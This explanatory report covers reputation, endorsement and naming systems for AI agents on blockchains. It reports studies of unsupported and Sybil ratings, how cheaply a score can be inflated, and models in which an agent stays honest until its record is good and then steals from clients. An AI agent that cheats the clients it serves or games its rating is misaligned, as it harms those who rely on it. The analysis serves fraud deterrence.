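Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026 and counted 173,473 registrations. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

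| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that left feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
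| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the rest look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file, and owners who added one later almost always did so within a day. Nearly half of Ethereum's agents came from 446 bulk transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but 85% of the agents with a usable description used one of two templates, both for trading agents.

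The true share of working agents could be lower or higher than measured. It could be lower because a declared service may not respond when another agent calls it. It could be higher because the researchers accepted a file as valid only if one field exactly matched the standard's official identifier, which would exclude a working agent with a slightly different file. Concentrated ownership can also have an innocent explanation. One account on Base, owned by the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 agent tokens and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

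A revised version of the survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), with data to 1 September 2026, counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. This is three times the May figure, but the May figure covered only three blockchains, so the comparison doesn't show how fast registrations on those three grew. The survey also counts 432,913 payments on Base through x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request in digital currency, and concludes that economic activity is still limited.

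A separate analysis of Ethereum alone, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that by 9 June 2026 about 95% of agents had no client on record, and only 35 had more than four. Most ratings came from ordinary wallet addresses rather than registered agents, which OB-David takes as a sign that people still drive the system. That inference is weak, since an AI agent can use an ordinary wallet too. A reader commenting on the analysis also objected that much of the work between agents may happen off the blockchain, which this kind of data can't capture.

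### Ratings without evidence

The contract doesn't check whether a client has ever dealt with the agent it rates, so Xiong and colleagues looked in the linked files for evidence of an interaction. They counted a record as having payment proof if the file gave a payment reference, and as having a task link if it named a task or tool call. More than 98% of records had neither. On Base, where payment proofs were most common, only 0.6% of records included one, or roughly 700 records for 28,592 rated agents.

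Clients may have left out the evidence, so the researchers also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in USDC, a digital dollar, require. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The check was generous because it counted a payment to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

Genuine feedback doesn't always involve a payment on the blockchain, since a monitoring service can test whether an agent responds, and a client can try a free service or pay by card. But a payment agent that finds a rating of 95 with no file attached can't tell whether it came from a customer, a monitor or the agent's owner using a second address.

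### Averages of unlike numbers

Clients also use the value field for very different things. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the values ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100. If the bakery rates an agent 4 out of 5 and a florist rates the same agent 80 out of 100, they agree, but the mean of the two values is 42.

On Base, 730 records contained an agent's revenue, and most of these values were far above 100. Another 2,946 records under the tag "trade" all had the value 0. Selecting a single tag keeps revenue out of a quality score, but it wouldn't fix the "review" ratings, because the clients used different scales under that tag.

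The designers deliberately left the field open. A single contract can store star ratings, response times, uptime percentages and investment losses, and developers don't need permission to measure something new. But readers have to work out what each number means.

### How many fake ratings move a score

Because the contract accepts enormous values, one rating can move an unfiltered mean to almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the mean to *t*. For an agent with 200 ratings that average 80, one rating of 3,095 raises the mean to 95, and one of −13,990 lowers it to 10. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would lower that mean to zero.

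A score provider can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker would then have to submit several ratings of 100. After *k* of them, the mean is:

(*nm* + 100*k*) / (*n* + *k*)

For this to reach a threshold *t*, *k* must be at least:

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

The result is rounded up to a whole number. The examples below use the study's median fee on Base, $0.0027 per record.

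| Existing ratings | Their mean | Threshold | Top ratings needed | Fees on Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 90 | 2 | $0.01 |
| 200 | 80 | 90 | 200 | $0.54 |
| 200 | 80 | 95 | 600 | $1.62 |
| 200 | 80 | 99 | 3,800 | $10.26 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 90 | 10,000 | $27.00 |

A long history makes an attack slightly more expensive, but most agents don't have one. Among ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to reach a mean of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. One fake rating usually costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents. An attacker who wants the ratings to come from many clients must also create and fund the extra addresses.

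Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with what agents on Base had received through x402, a median of $0.70, or about 259 times the median fee. Faking a rating is therefore cheap even by the standards of this small market, but past income is a poor measure of what a fraud could earn. An invoicing agent with almost no income could still use a fake score to send the wholesaler a bill for €4,800.

### Why a median is only a partial fix

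Extreme ratings affect the median, the middle value when all ratings are in order, much less than they affect the mean. If all 200 existing ratings are 80, a single new rating of 3,095 leaves the median at 80. An attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control the median completely.

But once a provider limits values to the range from 0 to 100, the median is not always harder to manipulate than the mean. If an agent has 200 ratings of 80, raising the mean to 90 takes 200 more ratings of 100, and raising the median to 100 takes 201. If the 200 ratings are all 70, raising the mean to 90 takes 400 ratings of 100, but raising the median to 100 still takes 201. At a quarter of a cent per rating, each of these manipulations costs a dollar or less.

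The median also hides rare failures. Suppose an agent cheats five of its 100 clients, who rate it 0, and the other 95 rate it 100. The mean is 95, but the median is 100. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 5% of ratings before averaging would also be 100. For a wholesaler that can't accept more than one bad invoice in 400, those five ratings are the most important part of the record. A median may work well for response times, but a payment agent's record also needs the number of failures.

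### Finding Sybils through their first funder

A new address needs a small amount of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments to look for reviewers that one party might control. For each reviewer, they found the address that first sent it money, then the address that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same address. They extended the groups across all three blockchains and left out funders that were smart contracts.

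On Ethereum, this test flagged 73.5% of reviewers, who had written 41.4% of the ratings in use there. On BNB Smart Chain, it flagged 59.2% of reviewers, who had written 96.3% of the ratings in use, and on Base it flagged 90.6%, who had written 92.6%.

Wallets can share a first funder for innocent reasons. If the bakery and the florist each fund their first wallet from the same currency exchange, and the exchange pays out from an ordinary address, the two wallets will be linked even if the test leaves out smart contracts. An app that pays its new users' first fees would create the same pattern. If the baker then sends a supplier's wallet its first money, the supplier joins the group too. The test can also miss fake reviewers, because a careful attacker could fund each one from a different exchange.

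The behaviour of at least the largest flagged groups makes it more likely that their members were coordinating. They worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and tags. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. The researchers consider this more consistent with automated rating than with independent reviews. But without a list of reviewers known to be honest, nobody can tell how many of the flags are wrong.

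The researchers then removed all the flagged ratings. This left 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no feedback, as well as 3,356 of 4,310 on BNB Smart Chain and 247 of 1,559 on Ethereum. A score provider using the Beta method would have to give all these agents the same score as a newcomer.

For agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the displayed score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. This doesn't look like a simple campaign to inflate scores. Some of the flagged addresses may belong to automated services that rate thousands of agents without favouring any of them. The study didn't test whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

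### What the designers leave to others

In the deployed version, a reader has to name the clients whose ratings should count, and the designers never offered the unfiltered average as a trust score. If the wholesaler trusts ten auditors and lists only their addresses, a million fake ratings from other addresses won't change the result. In Ethereum's earlier text, the designers made client lists optional but already warned about unfiltered results, and they expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers.

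ERC-8004 leaves protection against Sybils to applications. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs a public website for browsing ERC-8004 records, defends this choice on the grounds that no single policy suits every use. Its site gives less weight to ratings from addresses with little history, which also weakens complaints from honest newcomers, as the Beta method's weighting of raters does. A marketplace for €5 jobs might reasonably choose a different balance from a bank. CryptoSlate, a news site, describes the standard as closer to a shared feed of events than to a public rating like Yelp's. Marketplaces, insurers and auditors would each compute their own scores from that feed.

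Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet and that outside score providers have to work with the same unsupported ratings. They make six recommendations:

1. Define one test for whether a registered agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
2. Give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
3. Provide a safer summary than the plain mean, with limits on extreme values and on each reviewer's influence.
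4. Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify.
5. Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it.
6. Supply a default filter that groups reviewers by funding source or verified identity.

The designers' defence is strongest for the first, third and last of these, because any score provider can already do them without changing the contracts. One provider, Helixa, ignores the contract's mean and computes its own score for agents on Base. The researchers object that this helps only the people who use Helixa. This is a fair objection, because a hurried developer will probably use whatever summary the standard supplies. But a default filter's mistakes would affect every application that relied on it. If it grouped people by funding source, it could discount thousands of customers of the same exchange, and attackers would know exactly which pattern to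 avoid.

The second and fourth recommendations are harder to leave to others because they concern what clients record. If the bakery doesn't record whether its 4 is out of 5 or 100, a score provider can only guess. If it doesn't cite the payment, a provider may never connect the complaint to a real sale. As a cautious first step, the researchers suggest letting clients submit ratings without evidence, but marking those ratings and reporting supported and unsupported counts separately. A relying party could then see, for example, that an agent has 3 supported ratings and 400 unsupported ones.

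Even a verified payment doesn't prove that a client is independent. An owner can pay its own agent from a second address, get the money back and leave a perfect rating with a genuine payment reference, for little more than the fees. The fourth recommendation therefore works much better alongside a way to identify reviewers controlled by the agent's owner. The recommendation also makes the privacy problem worse, since a public payment reference can reveal how much the client spent.

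For the fifth recommendation, the researchers propose either a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute or more weight for reviewers who have paid more. Both would make fake ratings more expensive. But a deposit would also discourage honest complaints, and the eBay research suggests many unhappy buyers already stay silent. Weighting by payments would be less effective if owners can move money in a circle.

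Some developers already connect ratings to transactions. In a forum thread that Merlini Ferrão started in *ERC-8004* (2026), the maker of a service called Assay Protocol wrote that its payment contract submits a rating after each successful settlement. The contract holds the client's money until it settles the job, so each rating follows a real payment. But a system that reports only successful settlements would leave out the failures that a relying party most needs to know about. The contract also submits Assay's own score for the agent, from 0 to 1,000, rather than the client's opinion of the job. Unless Assay rescales this score first, it would distort any average of ratings out of 100.

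The split between blockchains creates another problem for score providers. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on different blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, another proposed extension, would combine an agent's ratings from all blockchains into one score. This would help an honest agent that works on several blockchains. But if every rating counted equally, an attacker could submit fake ratings on Base for a twentieth of Ethereum's fee and change the score that Ethereum users see.

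### The missing validation registry

The validation registry would add checks by someone other than a client. Under Ethereum's revision of about September 2025, the agent's owner chooses a validator and sends it a link to the inputs and outputs of a job, along with their hash. The validator checks the work and records a result from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failed and 100 passed. The validator may update the result later.

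The designers had three main kinds of check in mind. Validators could rerun the job, putting up money that they could lose if they report dishonestly. A cryptographic proof could show that a particular AI model produced the output from the given input. Or the agent could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about which code it ran.

These checks could detect an operator that advertises one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. An agent running the right software could still bill for goods that never arrived, so the checks couldn't by themselves show that an invoice is correct. The owner could also submit only easy jobs and choose a friendly validator, so a relying party would need to know how many jobs the agent completed without a check.

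Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the three main networks by 13 May 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), from late April, lists the registry as running only on test networks while a working group settles how to handle trusted execution environments. Chain.Love's copy of the contracts includes working code for the registry, with a warning that this part of the standard is still under discussion and will be revised later in the year. In June, the Monad blockchain's documentation still gave the registry's address as "coming soon". The official repository added contracts for 0G's network the same month, but 0G Labs (2026) lists only identity and reputation contracts among them. There is no clear evidence that anyone has deployed the validation registry on a main network since.

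## When an agent can abandon a bad record

An operator whose agent has collected bad ratings under ERC-8004 can register a new agent and leave the ratings behind. Operators will do this whenever relying parties treat an agent with a bad record worse than one with no record, so no registry can make the penalty for misconduct harsher than being treated as a newcomer.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's fraud

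Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled what happens when people can abandon a bad record in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large group are paired at random in each round. Both do well if they cooperate, but each does better by cheating the other. Everyone can look up the past behaviour recorded under each name. Some players leave over time and new ones replace them, and anyone can take a new name for free.

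If names were permanent, a group could sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with known cheats. When new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer in the next round, so the group can't welcome newcomers without also welcoming cheats. Cooperation can still survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, and newcomers put up with it because good standing is worth having later. Honest newcomers get the same treatment, so the group loses the profitable deals it could have made with them.

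Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention does significantly better if players occasionally make mistakes. A group could trust every newcomer and threaten to stop trusting all of them after the first fraud, but this works only if nobody makes mistakes, because some honest player would otherwise soon trigger the threat by accident.

One of the two remedies they discussed is an entry fee. If a new name costs more than a player can gain by cheating once, the others can trust newcomers immediately. But some honest players stay away because they expect to earn less than the fee.

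The other remedy is to give each person one free name per marketplace that they can't replace. The person makes up a name and disguises it mathematically. An issuer checks who the person is and that they have not had a name for this marketplace before, then signs the disguised name without being able to read it. The signature remains valid after the person removes the disguise. Anyone can then check that this is the holder's only name in that marketplace, but even the issuer can't tell whose name it is.

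### What cheating has to earn

How long newcomers have to pay dues depends on how much an agent could gain by cheating. For example, an agent might earn an honest profit of 10 per period. If its operator has a discount factor of 0.95, a profit one period from now is worth 95% of the same profit today, and all the agent's profits together are worth 10/(1 − 0.95), or 200.

If the agent cheats, it collects a one-time gain and returns under a new name. Suppose rebuilding a record takes ten periods, including the one in which it cheated, and the agent earns nothing else during them. Starting again is then worth 200 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 120, which is 80 less than keeping the old record. Cheating is profitable for the operator only if the one-time gain is larger than this loss plus any direct cost of the reset.

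| Periods without profit | Value of starting again | Cheating pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 180 | about 20 plus the reset cost |
| 10 | about 120 | about 80 plus the reset cost |
| 20 | about 72 | about 128 plus the reset cost |
| Never recovers | 0 | 200 plus the reset cost |

An honest newcomer goes through the same ten periods, so on the day it registers, its future profits are worth 120 rather than 200. The loss of 80 that deters cheats therefore falls on every honest newcomer too. A registry can't reduce that loss without also weakening the deterrent, unless it can tell honest newcomers from cheats.

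The example assumes that the gain from cheating stays the same however good the agent's record is. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an agent's record has a level (how good its ratings are) and a depth (how much evidence supports them). An agent needs both to attract business, so excellent ratings from two clients bring in little work, as do thousands of poor ratings.

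In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the business that clients have entrusted to it. It cheats if:

*θv* − *r* + *β* × *V*(after cheating) > *fv* − *c* + *β* × *V*(after honest work)

Here *v* is the value of the business the agent handles in one period, *θ* is the share it could steal, and *f* is its fee as a share of that business. The cost of doing good work is *c*, the direct cost of starting again is *r*, and *β* is the discount factor. *V* is the value of all future periods, which depends on the agent's record by then.

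A better record increases both *V* after honest work, which gives the agent more to lose, and *v*, which gives it more to steal. Gatta and colleagues compare the two effects in the case where each period changes the record only very slightly. In that case, a better record makes cheating more tempting if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), the fee added up over all future periods.

In the paper's numerical examples, the agent's fee is 6% of the business it handles, and it could steal 70%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees add up to 120% of one period's business, so a better record gives the agent more reason to stay honest. With a factor of 0.9, they add up to only 60%, which is less than the agent could steal. With the examples' other values, the formula implies that such an agent would stay honest while its record was weak and cheat once its record was good enough to bring it more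 than about 45% of the maximum possible business. A high score is therefore not enough to protect a relying party making a large payment, even if every rating behind the score is genuine.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer for 300 levels and 300 depths, and measured the share of these combinations in which cheating pays. The share generally shrinks when the operator cares more about future profits. It is a poor guide to how many real agents would cheat, because real agents aren't spread evenly over all possible records.

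Cheating was also generally profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to start again under a new name than when it could keep the old one. If a registry averages ratings and the latest period counts for 1%, a theft that earns the worst possible rating lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.99. The agent keeps nearly all of its reputation, so it doesn't need a new name. Relying parties can make the thief start again only if the registry shows serious fraud separately from the average and they then stop dealing with that name.

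These results all come from a theoretical model that uses illustrative values and leaves out fake ratings and random errors. The model can show which quantities matter, but nobody has yet measured them for a real market of AI agents.

### Deposits that a cheat would lose

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats, which blockchain developers call a stake, makes cheating more expensive. In the simplified example, cheating pays only if the agent gains more than 80 from it. A deposit of 100 would raise that threshold to 180 if locking up the money cost nothing. If it costs 1 per period in lost interest, honest profit falls from 10 to 9, so the agent has slightly less to lose by cheating and the threshold is about 172. If it costs 5 per period, the threshold is 140.

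Gatta and colleagues set the deposit as a percentage of the business that the agent handles. The percentage needed depends on how quickly a cheat can recover. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 3% per period for locked-up money, their formula for slowly changing records implies that a deposit of about 8% would keep even the best-rated agent honest. But this formula assumes that an agent that starts again will get almost no business from then on. If the agent could rebuild its record immediately, the prospect of losing future profits would not deter cheating, and the deposit would have to be about 61%, leaving aside the cost of doing good work. Deposits therefore have to be largest where agents lose least by starting again, which is also where registries most need them.

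Deposits can also do some harm. If locking up money costs more per period than 1 − *β*, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because honest work becomes less profitable. Under the paper's assumptions, this never makes an honest agent cheat when records change very slowly, but the paper does not settle what happens when deposits are so large that they use up the whole fee. It also finds that, among agents that never cheat, a larger deposit reduces effort, because the business that better ratings bring in is worth less. The paper recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and collateral that either earns interest or has few other uses.

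Someone also has to decide when an agent loses its deposit. If the bakery says the invoicing agent billed it twice and the packaging firm says there were two deliveries, a blockchain contract can't determine who is right. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed standard, ERC-8183, in which a contract holds the client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This reduces what the agent can steal, but both sides have to trust the evaluator.

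### Accepting only agents that someone vouches for

A relying party can avoid much of the problem by ignoring strangers. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry of endorsements between agents. The registry identifies each agent by its name in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), such as alice.eth. The proposal is in "Review" status, so its rules can still change. An endorsement is either marginal or full. It can apply to everything or only to one area, such as commerce, and it can have an expiry date. A relying party accepts an agent if a chain of endorsements leads from a party it has chosen, normally itself, to that agent.

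Suppose the wholesaler fully endorses its auditor and marginally endorses a haulier. The auditor fully endorses the bakery, and the bakery marginally endorses the packaging firm's invoicing agent. A fraudster has registered 1,000 names that all fully endorse one another.

To be accepted, the invoicing agent submits the chain from the wholesaler through the auditor and the bakery. Software outside the blockchain has to find this chain, because a search of the whole network would be too expensive for a contract. In Ethereum's text of the standard from about October 2026, the contract then checks the chain as follows:

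1. It counts the endorsements. The default limit is five, and this chain has three.
2. It checks that no name appears twice.
3. It checks that the wholesaler has not denied anyone on the chain. A denial is a refusal to rely on a name, whoever else endorses it.
4. It checks each endorsement. The level has to be high enough, the expiry date must not have passed, and the endorser must not have denied the next name. The default minimum is marginal, so this chain passes.
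5. If the wholesaler has named anchors, which are parties it especially trusts, it checks that the chain passes through at least one of them.

The fraudster's 1,000 names all fail because none of their almost one million endorsements comes from anyone the wholesaler trusts, even indirectly. Switching to a new name doesn't help the fraudster either, because it starts without endorsements.

But if the haulier carelessly endorses one of the fraudster's names, that name can endorse the other 999, and the wholesaler's contract would accept all of them under the default settings. The standard limits the length of a chain, but not how many agents can get in through one bad endorsement or how much money they can take. None of its functions makes an endorser pay a deposit or a penalty, so the haulier risks only its reputation.

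The wholesaler can use stricter settings. If it accepts only full endorsements, it rejects the fraudster's names, but also the invoicing agent, which the bakery endorsed only marginally. If the wholesaler chooses the auditor as an anchor, the chain through the haulier fails and the one through the bakery passes. This works only as long as the auditor doesn't also endorse the haulier.

If the auditor endorses the haulier, the wholesaler can't keep the fraudster out by withdrawing its own endorsement of the haulier, because the chain from the wholesaler through the auditor to the haulier still works. The wholesaler can instead deny the haulier, which makes every chain that includes the haulier fail for the wholesaler while other companies can still rely on it. But a denial applies to a name, not to the party behind it. If two endorsed names point to the same blockchain address and the wholesaler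 denies one, the address can still get in through the other.

A cheat can also buy a good record. Whoever takes over an ENS name inherits the endorsements others gave it, even if the previous owner let the name lapse. For important uses, the standard recommends that endorsements expire after at most 90 days. It also advises anyone relying on an endorsement to check whether the name has been registered again since the endorsement was given, because the contract itself can't check this.

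Bryan took endorsement chains from OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages, and describes this model as proven over more than 25 years. But OpenPGP users judge whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person named on it, and separately record, in private, how far they trust that person to check other people's keys. Neither judgement covers whether the person will deliver goods or send honest invoices. ERC-8107 uses a single public trust level for everything, so OpenPGP's long history is weak evidence that endorsement chains can keep out dishonest agents.

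The two systems also count endorsements differently. GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, accepts a key with one signature from a fully trusted person or, by default, three from marginally trusted people. ERC-8107 evaluates each chain of endorsements separately. Its default settings accept a single marginal chain, so they are more lenient than GnuPG's. It becomes stricter than GnuPG if the wholesaler requires full endorsements, because then no number of marginal ones is enough. An application could check several chains and combine the results, but the standard doesn't define how.

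### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* starts from a similar network but puts an amount of money on every link. If two honest agents each extend a limit of 10 to a dishonest one, honest agents can have at most 20 at risk with it and any agents behind it combined. This limit holds even if the dishonest agent creates any number of identities with limits of 1,000 towards each other, because the money still has to cross one of the two links of 10 to reach them.

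For a payment, let the wholesaler extend €6,000 to its auditor and the auditor extend €5,000 to the packaging firm. A bill for €4,800 fits within both limits. The contract pays the firm and reserves €4,800 on each link, so other payments can't use the same trust at the same time. What happens next depends on the wholesaler's rating:

- A positive rating releases both reservations and creates a direct link of €4,800 from the wholesaler to the firm.
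- A neutral rating only releases the reservations.
- A negative rating removes the €4,800 from both links for good, leaving €1,200 and €200.

The wholesaler doesn't get its money back after a negative rating. *AgentValve* limits how much honest agents can lose in total and leaves refunds to other systems.

The limit also depends on victims leaving ratings. If the wholesaler doesn't rate the payment before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the missing rating as neutral, and the full €5,000 becomes available again. The security analysis assumes that honest clients always respond in time. On eBay, many unhappy buyers left no feedback, and if clients of AI agents behave the same way, a cheat could take €4,800 from one silent client after another.

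The limit also doesn't stop an agent from building up trust in order to abuse it. Each positively rated payment adds its full value to the limits that honest agents extend to the firm. After €100,000 of honest work, those agents could have another €100,000 at risk with the firm. At a 10% profit margin, the firm earned €10,000 from that work and may now be able to steal ten times as much. This is the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe, although *AgentValve* at least ties it to real payments from honest clients.

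Dishonest buyers could attack the network too, by paying honest agents and then rating them badly to use up their limits. A buyer first has to earn a link into the honest part of the network by paying someone there and rating the payment positively. The protocol also limits the number of links in a chain. With a maximum of five, an attacker who pays honest agents €100 in total can destroy at most €400 of the trust between them.

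The researchers tested a prototype on a local copy of the Ethereum software, using a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and artificial payments. They compared *AgentValve* with two simple rules that set a spending limit from all of an agent's positive ratings, either by counting them or by adding up their reported value. They adjusted these rules to allow the same loss as *AgentValve* when the attacker had one identity. Fake identities can keep adding positive ratings under the simple rules, but under *AgentValve* the money at risk stayed within the fixed limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. In the tests with dishonest buyers, the damage reached but didn't exceed the theoretical maximum.

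The contract refuses any payment that would break a limit, so these results mainly confirm that the code does what the proof requires. Transfers between Ethereum accounts also can't show whether clients of AI agents would rate honestly and on time. The most practical result is that approving an ordinary payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's price at the time. That is negligible for a bill of €4,800, but it could exceed the price of a small request to a data service.

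### Newcomers and incumbents

Under ERC-8107, an honest newcomer has to find someone already in the network who will vouch for it. A florist's agent with no contacts fails in the same way as the fraudster's 1,000 names. An established operator can endorse its own new agents on the first day, so it needs an outside endorser only once, while each new competitor has to find its own. Auditors that many relying parties name as anchors can decide who enters the market, and could charge for entry.

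*AgentValve* lets a new agent join by paying a non-refundable fee, in return for which it receives a money limit of the same size. These limits are set aside by TrustRoots, trusted parties that the network's designers choose when it starts. An attacker who pays €100 for a new identity can therefore put only €100 of other people's money at risk with it, so taking a new identity just to cheat once brings no profit. These guarantees assume that every TrustRoot is honest.

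The packaging firm could pay a fee of €100 and start with small jobs. Before it could receive a payment of €4,800, it would need positive ratings on at least €4,700 of earlier work, from clients who have links to the wholesaler. A firm that sends many small bills might reach that total within weeks. A firm that sells a few large machines a year would have to pay a very large fee or find another way to win trust.

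A refundable deposit costs honest newcomers less than either a fee or a long period of distrust. In the simplified example, a fee of 80 deters a cheat as well as ten periods without profit, and either one costs an honest newcomer 80. If the newcomer instead deposits 80 and locked-up money costs 1% per period, it loses 0.8 per period, which is worth 16 in total. A deposit separates honest agents from cheats because only the cheats lose it. This works only if whoever rules on disputes rarely makes mistakes, since a false complaint could cost an honest newcomer the full 80. Newcomers also need to have the money to deposit, which is easier for a large company than for an individual.

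Even honest incumbents have reason to favour high barriers to entry, because they have already got past them and keeping others out protects their prices. A registry maintainer that depends on incumbents for its income may therefore set fees and waiting periods higher than fraud prevention requires. It could publish how long honest newcomers take to win their first large job, so that outsiders can notice if the barriers rise when fraud hasn't.

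### Naming the operator

Gatta and colleagues distinguish the identity that a blockchain records from the person or company that bears the economic consequences. ERC-8004 supplies only the blockchain identity. If the registry required every agent to have an operator with a verified legal identity, a new agent number would no longer hide an old record. The registry could show the wholesaler that the company behind a week-old agent had abandoned three others after complaints. Victims could sue, which would reduce what a cheat gets to keep. An owner would also find it harder to pose as hundreds of happy customers.

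An operator could then escape a bad record by setting up a new company instead of a new agent. This costs much more than creating a blockchain address, but it may still be cheap compared with a fraud of €4,800. To prevent it, the registry would have to track the people who own and run each company, including those who use a relative or a paid stand-in. A lawsuit helps little if the operator has no money or lives in a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment, and it is rarely worth the cost for a bill of €60. Fully identifying an operator also doesn't prevent its agent from making expensive mistakes.

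How much privacy an operator loses depends on who can see the link between agent and operator. If the link is public, competitors can list all of a company's agents and trace its suppliers even more easily through public ratings. An individual might use one agent to buy medical advice and another to support a political campaign, and a public registry would connect both to their name. An unfair complaint in one market could then count against that person in every other market.

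Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names avoid most of this exposure. A person would have one name in each marketplace, and nobody could connect it to their legal identity or to their names elsewhere. But victims couldn't find out whom to sue, and a cheat could start afresh in the next marketplace. The names would also have to belong to operators rather than agents, because one operator may have good reasons to run 50 agents. Anyone could then see that all 50 had the same operator, even without knowing who it was. People could sell or lend their names, and anyone who lost a key or received an unjust rating would have no second chance unless the marketplace let old evidence fade.

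A registry could also verify the operator's identity, tell relying parties only that it has done so, and reveal the name if a court or an agreed arbitrator orders it. This would keep competitors from finding out which agents a company runs while giving victims someone to pursue. But the maintainer would hold a list of everyone who runs a registered agent, which would attract hackers and governments, and operators would have to trust it not to reveal names too readily.

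The wholesaler could accept anonymous agents for bills of up to €60, cap the total outstanding across all of them, and require a verified operator for a bill of €4,800. New and privacy-conscious operators could then build a record on small jobs without giving their names, and a cheat who kept resetting could never take more than that cap at any one time.

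## Agent Name Service: following an agent through new versions and owners

Even if the wholesaler knows which company runs the invoicing agent, it may not be dealing with the agent that earned the record. Suppose an auditor tests the agent in March and finds no problems. In May the packaging firm replaces the agent's language model, and in August it sells the agent to a competitor. The agent keeps its name, address and rating, so the payment agent retrieves the same good record.

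Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed standard that ties each agent to an internet domain and requires a new registration whenever the agent's software changes. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft from April, describes the second version. Its lead author, Scott Courtney, works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and every ANS agent needs one. The draft expired in October. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now runs ANS and has newer documents, which may differ in detail from the draft.

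### A new registration for every version

To register version 1.0 of its invoicing agent, the packaging firm sends a registration authority its domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent accepts work, and a request for a certificate. The April draft then has the authority do the following:

1. It checks that the firm controls the domain. The firm has to publish a code from the authority in the domain's DNS records or on its web server.
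2. It obtains a server certificate, the kind that ordinary websites use, or accepts one the firm already has. This certificate names the domain but not the version, so it stays valid through upgrades.
3. It obtains an identity certificate that names both the domain and the version. A private certificate authority has to issue it, because industry rules don't allow public ones to include this type of name.
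4. It enters the registration in a transparency log. From then on, the firm can revoke the registration but can't edit it.
5. It gives the firm the certificates and the text of several DNS records to publish. One record points to the log entry.

When the firm changes the agent's code or settings, it has to register version 1.1 by the same steps. The new log entry links to the registration it replaces. The log also records renewals, expiries and revocations, so anyone can follow the agent's registered history from one version to the next.

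The domain check doesn't prove that the domain belongs to the right company. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier while a fraudster runs a convincing fake on a similar domain. Because the fraudster controls that domain, the fake could pass the basic ANS check. Operators can add stronger evidence, such as a certificate that names a verified organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for companies, but the draft doesn't require either. The wholesaler therefore needs to get the packaging firm's real domain from a reliable source, such as a signed contract.

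Two versions of an agent can be active at once, which makes it harder to know which one did a job. The invoicing agent reveals its version when it contacts the payment agent, because it presents its identity certificate, but if the payment agent makes the call, it receives only the server certificate, which is the same for both versions of the invoicing agent. Comparing versions therefore requires the version number in each feedback record, and sometimes the client can get it only from the agent's operator.

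### A transparency log with four entries

A transparency log lets outsiders check that its operator hasn't quietly changed old entries. GoDaddy based its log on the design that certificate authorities use to publish the website certificates they issue. Suppose the log contains four entries:

- A: the packaging firm registers version 1.0.
- B: a florist registers an agent.
- C: the packaging firm registers version 1.1, replacing 1.0.
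- D: the packaging firm revokes version 1.0.

The log operator computes a hash of each entry. It then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

*h*(AB) = hash of *h*(A) and *h*(B)

*h*(CD) = hash of *h*(C) and *h*(D)

root = hash of *h*(AB) and *h*(CD)

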